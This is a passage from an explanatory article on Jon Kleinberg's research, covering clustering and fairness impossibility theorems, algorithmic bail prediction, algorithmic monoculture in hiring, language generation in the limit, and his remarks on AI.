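Suppose some method meets all three conditions. By richness, there is a set of distances X for which it puts every point in a group of its own, and a set Y for which it puts at least two points together. Shrink all the distances in X by the same factor until each is smaller than the matching distance in Y. By scale invariance, every point is still alone. Now stretch each distance to match the one in Y. No two points share a group, so by consistency they all remain alone. But the distances are now Y, for which the method puts at least two points together, so no such method can exist.

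Any two of the conditions can be met by a method that keeps joining the closest points, depending on when it stops. If it stops at a fixed number of groups, it violates only richness. If it stops when the next gap exceeds 10 kilometres, it violates only scale invariance, and if it stops at a fixed fraction of the largest distance, it violates only consistency.

Consistency is probably the easiest condition to give up. If the towns in one group contract into two tight bunches while the distance between the bunches stays the same, many people would now see two groups, but consistency requires the method to keep reporting one.

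### Bursts, new links and denser networks

Kleinberg also studied how data and networks change over time. His method for detecting bursts treats a stream of messages as switching between slow and fast rates, and penalizes each switch so that brief flurries don't count as bursts. Sipics (2006) noted in *The Way We Think About What It Means to Know Things* that the method would have picked out Hurricane Katrina in the news from August and September 2005.

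Kleinberg and David Liben-Nowell asked in 2003 how well a network's current links predict future ones, for example whether two researchers with many co-authors in common will soon write a paper together. In 2005, Kleinberg, Jure Leskovec and Christos Faloutsos found that several real networks, including citations between papers, become denser as they grow. The number of links increases faster than the number of nodes, and the typical distance between nodes often shrinks. The usual models had assumed that this distance would slowly increase.

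## What did Kleinberg's work on prediction and fairness find?

From the mid-2010s, Kleinberg also worked on predictions about individual people, such as whether a defendant will return to court. His main collaborator was Sendhil Mullainathan, who had studied economics, mathematics and computer science as a Cornell undergraduate. Mullainathan began applying machine learning to human decisions in 2012, according to Simison's *Sendhil Mullainathan* (2025).

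*Prediction Policy Problems*, a 2015 paper by Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan, Jens Ludwig and Ziad Obermeyer, argues that some policy decisions depend on cause and effect, while others need only a good forecast. A farmer considering a rain dance needs to know whether dancing brings rain, but someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know whether it will rain.

Kleinberg explained his interest in such questions to Horwich (2022), in *Social policy in the age of algorithms*. He said that many hard problems involve systems "at the boundary of computational, economic, and social concerns". People increasingly trade and talk through algorithms, so social scientists have to consider what the algorithms do, and designers have to allow for human biases. He had been telling audiences since 2006 that social media would seriously affect society, which was "a bit of a hard sell" at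 the time.

### Judges and bail

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. New York law told judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court, so the decision was almost entirely a prediction. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges' decisions with an algorithm's, using records of more than 700,000 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013.

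The comparison is difficult because the records show what released defendants did, but not what jailed defendants would have done. This is called the selective labels problem. Suppose judges jail people who behave menacingly in court, and this behavior isn't recorded. An algorithm trained on the calmer people they released would then underestimate the risk of the menacing ones.

The team got around this by comparing judges who differ in strictness but hear similar cases, because cases are assigned almost at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 70. Court records show which of the lenient judge's 80 missed their court dates. If the algorithm jails the 10 of them it rates riskiest, it releases 70 of 100, as the strict judge does. If fewer of the algorithm's 70 missed their court dates than the strict judge's 70, the algorithm made better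 choices about which additional defendants to jail.

This method can only test the effect of jailing more people, so to simulate an algorithm that makes every decision, the team also had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, based on released defendants with similar records. In that simulation, the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, but the other categories, including violent crime, also fell.

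Much of the possible improvement involved the riskiest defendants. Judges released nearly half of the 1% whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear in court.

The simulated reductions in crime or jailing might not occur in practice, because judges can ignore a risk score and often overrule such tools. Simison reports that New York City judges now use a tool that the researchers built, but that alone doesn't show that crime or jailing fell by close to the simulated amounts.

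Judges may also have aims besides getting defendants back to court, such as preventing violence or treating racial groups equally, and an algorithm that ignored those aims would look better than it was. Kleinberg and colleagues replied that violent crime fell too, and that the algorithm could achieve its gains while reducing racial disparities. This answers the objection well for aims that the records can measure, but not for others, as when a judge releases a risky defendant because her children have nobody else to look after them.

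Researchers are still working on the problem of selective labels. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) welcomed new statistical methods that Ben-Michael and colleagues developed and tested on criminal justice data.

Kleinberg would rather use machine learning to check judges' decisions than to replace judges, according to the NYU Center for Data Science. It could help check whether a judge is influenced by things that should not matter, such as how a defendant dresses. He made a similar point about hiring to Horwich. A recruiter can't reliably say whether she would have hired the same person from a different school, but anyone with access to an algorithm can change the applicant's school and run it again.

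Such a test is useful because an algorithm trained on recruiters' choices will copy their biases. It learns what they did, which may differ from what they wanted. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argued that algorithms should infer people's mental states as well as predict their behaviour. They imagined a "smart pantry" that tracks what its owner eats and restocks it. Such a pantry could keep buying crisps for someone who finishes every bag within reach but would prefer not to have them in the house.

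### Why risk scores cannot be fair in every way

In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending. They found that among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk. Defenders of COMPAS replied that defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race.

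Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that almost no score could satisfy both sides. Like Kleinberg's clustering theorem, theirs is an impossibility theorem with three conditions:

- **Calibration:** in each group, about 30% of the people with a score of 30% have the outcome, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance for people with the outcome:** their average score is the same in both groups.
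- **Balance for people without the outcome:** their average score is also the same in both groups.

The proof takes a few lines. Let *p* be a group's base rate, the share of its members who have the outcome. Let *y* be the average score of people with the outcome and *x* the average score of people without it. Balance makes *x* and *y* the same in both groups. Calibration makes the average score in each group equal to its base rate, so *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, or

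*p*(1 − *y*) = (1 − *p*)*x*.

If one group has a base rate of 0.5 and the other has a base rate of 0.2, this gives 1 − *y* = *x* for the first group and 1 − *y* = 4*x* for the second. Both can hold only if *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, so the score has to predict perfectly, giving 100% to everyone with the outcome and 0% to everyone else. The same is true for any two different base rates. If the base rates are equal, a score can meet all three conditions by giving everybody the base rate, but it then can't be used to tell people apart.

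The same equation shows how large the conflict is. Suppose a calibrated score averages 80% in both groups for people with the outcome. People without it then average 20% in the first group and 5% in the second. If better data raise the 80% to 95%, these averages drop to 5% and 1.25%. The gap narrows, but people without the outcome still score four times as high in the first group as in the second. Real tools are far from perfect, and COMPAS is right only about 65% of the time.

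The theorem holds however the scores are produced, whether by a judge, a doctor or a computer. Kleinberg and colleagues gave the example of a disease that more women than men carry. Any imperfect test for it must violate at least one of the conditions.

They did not recommend which condition to give up, and they did not assess COMPAS or any other tool. The theorem also does not rule out fairness in general. In the same year, Hardt, Price and Srebro showed how to equalise both error rates for yes-or-no predictions by dropping calibration.

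A separate question is whether fairness makes predictions worse. Corbett-Davies and colleagues argued in 2017 that equalising error rates reduces public safety somewhat, because it means releasing some higher-risk defendants. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, disagree. Using causal methods, they found racial bias in the COMPAS data and found that models like COMPAS made it worse. Their main argument is that these models predict rearrest, which partly reflects whom the police choose to arrest. A fairness rule may therefore make a score worse at predicting rearrest without making it worse at predicting crime.

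This weakens the claim that fairness always reduces accuracy, but it doesn't affect the theorem, which holds for any outcome with unequal base rates. If the groups offended equally often and only their arrest rates differed, however, a score for offending could meet all three conditions. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai note that there are reliable data on who gets arrested but not on who commits crimes. Without reliable data on offending, it is also hard to check whether a fairer score predicts crime better.

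In later work with Mullainathan, Kleinberg found that simplifying an algorithm can make it less fair. He told Horwich that an algorithm with less information about each person starts to behave like a hurried human relying on stereotypes. He suggested adding information where this happens, even though simple models are easier to understand.

### When every employer uses the same algorithm

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved, for a model with two firms, that a shared algorithm can make hiring worse overall even if it is better than each recruiter it replaces. Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. In the model, the quality of hiring can fall without a sudden shock, such as a recession that makes every lender's algorithm fail at once. Critics had mostly worried about such shocks and about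 applicants whom every employer rejects.

A simple example shows how. Two firms each want to hire one person from a pool with one outstanding candidate and hundreds of ordinary ones. They choose in random order. Each firm's own recruiter ranks the outstanding candidate first half the time, and otherwise loses that candidate among the rest. A vendor's algorithm ranks the outstanding candidate first 70% of the time, but gives both firms the same ranking. A firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate is then:

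| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 52.5% | 35% |

Each firm does better using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each has a 35% chance of hiring the outstanding candidate, compared with 37.5% if both had kept their recruiters. This is because the shared algorithm misses the candidate for both firms 30% of the time, while two independent recruiters both miss the candidate 25% of the time.

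The theorem covers much more general rankings, under two conditions. The first is that when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is on average better than its second. The second is that a firm that picks second does better when the firm ahead of it uses a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, however accurate the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose even though they would hire better people if neither used it.

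To prove this, Kleinberg and Raghavan imagined an algorithm that starts out only as accurate as a recruiter and gradually improves. At first, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers its own recruiter, because an independent ranking is valuable. At some level of accuracy, 66.7% in the example, the firm does equally well with either. Its recruiter would do better still if the rival also used a recruiter, so both firms would gain by going back to recruiters. If the algorithm becomes slightly more accurate, each firm prefers to use it, but both are still worse off than if they both used recruiters. Similarly, the drivers in Easley and Kleinberg's textbook all take a new shortcut and all arrive later.

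The harm disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough. In the example, both firms benefit from sharing it if it finds the outstanding candidate more than 75% of the time.

Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that the possible loss also has a limit. (Robert Kleinberg is another Cornell computer scientist, and Tardos is Jon Kleinberg's co-author on *Algorithm Design*.) When every firm chooses its source of advice selfishly, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best arrangement would achieve. In the example, the firms find the outstanding candidate 85% of the time under the best arrangement, where one uses the algorithm and the other its recruiter, and 70% of the time when they choose selfishly.

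Their proof starts with the people the firms would hire under the best arrangement. When firms choose selfishly, an earlier firm may already have hired some of these people. If the people already hired account for at least half of the best arrangement's total value, the selfish outcome is worth at least half as much, because it includes them. If not, most of the value is still available when each firm's turn comes, and a firm could get its share by switching to the advice it would use under the best arrangement. Since no firm wants to switch, the firms must already be doing at least that well.

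The result holds for any number of firms and sources of advice, as long as each source is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly. The authors consider it reassuring, but it only limits the worst case, and losing half the value of all hires would still be a large loss.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied real hiring algorithms using about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics screened for 156 employers. Pymetrics scores applicants on how they play online games. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% received a negative recommendation for every one, more than chance would predict. Applicants would need to apply to 25 positions to keep the risk of receiving only negative recommendations below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

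They also found racial disparities that did not show in the overall figures. Across all applications, the algorithms recommended 52.5% of black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 0.90. Under American guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign if the difference is statistically significant. When the researchers examined each position separately, about 11% fell below that threshold for black applicants, and these positions received about 26% of black applicants' applications.

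The study is good evidence that rejections cluster on the same people. It does not test Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem, because the theorem is about the quality of the people hired and the data include only the recommendations. The monoculture was incomplete, since pymetrics trained its models on different employers' staff. When the researchers simulated everyone applying everywhere, at least one model recommended each applicant.

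In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that monoculture shuts more people out of work. Raghavan co-authored the 2021 model with Kleinberg. Hedden and Raghavan argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people left without one. When firms hire in turn from the same ranking, the runner-up for one job gets the next. Using many algorithms can also leave good people out. Someone whom every firm ranks second gets no offer if each firm has a different first choice.

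These arguments are compatible with the pymetrics findings, because Bommasani and colleagues counted rejections at the screening stage, whereas Hedden and Raghavan count who ends up with a job. Hedden and Raghavan think passing the screening stage is usually worth little to someone who isn't hired. Their argument is convincing about the total number of jobless people, but clustering still affects how many applications a particular person must send.

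Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of independent information more seriously, which is the problem in the 2021 model. Several different algorithms of equal quality do better than one of them used everywhere. A single algorithm that combines them all could do as well or better, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether building one is practical.

### Language, chess and working with machines

In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked what it takes to produce valid sentences from examples alone. An opponent secretly picks a language from an infinite list of candidates and reveals its sentences one at a time. After each, the generator must produce a new sentence, and from some point on all of its sentences must belong to the language. Work from the 1960s had shown that identifying the language is often impossible, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that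 generating from it is always possible. Their generator avoids errors by making ever narrower guesses about the language, so its sentences may make up a vanishing share of it. In 2025 Kleinberg and Fan Wei proved that a generator can always cover a positive share, and then that the best share it can guarantee is one half. If the opponent reveals only part of the language, the generator can still cover a share half as large as that part. The model leaves out probabilities and limits on computing time, so these results do not predict how often a chatbot makes things up.

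Kleinberg used chess to study human error, because computers can determine the perfect move in positions with few pieces. In 2016, he, Ashton Anderson and Mullainathan found that a position's difficulty predicted blunders better than the player's skill or remaining time did. He later helped develop Maia, a chess program that predicts the moves players of a given strength will make, including their mistakes.

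With Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, he also proved in 2024 that any fixed rule for combining a person's and an algorithm's calibrated yes-or-no forecasts will, in some situations, be less accurate than the worse of the two, unless it practically always follows the person or practically always follows the algorithm.

### What he has said about AI

Kleinberg discussed the responsibility of computer scientists in his 2024 prize remarks, and he has talked about algorithms and AI in interviews. He told Horwich that people working on algorithms should believe improvements are possible, without assuming that solutions will be easy. He also thinks algorithms cannot decide a policy's goal. An algorithm can predict how stimulus payments would spread through an economy, but a democratic society has to decide whether to increase overall activity or lift as many people as possible above some threshold.

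In 2023 he told Pfeifer, in *How Algorithms See Us—and How We Should Look At Them*, that tracing a single decision by a machine-learning system might take years, so people have to decide how much understanding they will give up for better performance, especially when the decisions affect others. Similarly, he said, if AI systems produce accurate theories of the climate or the human body that no scientist can follow, researchers will have to work out when to rely on them and whether to call this science. To judge students' use of AI assistants, he suggested asking whether the same help would be acceptable from a human friend.
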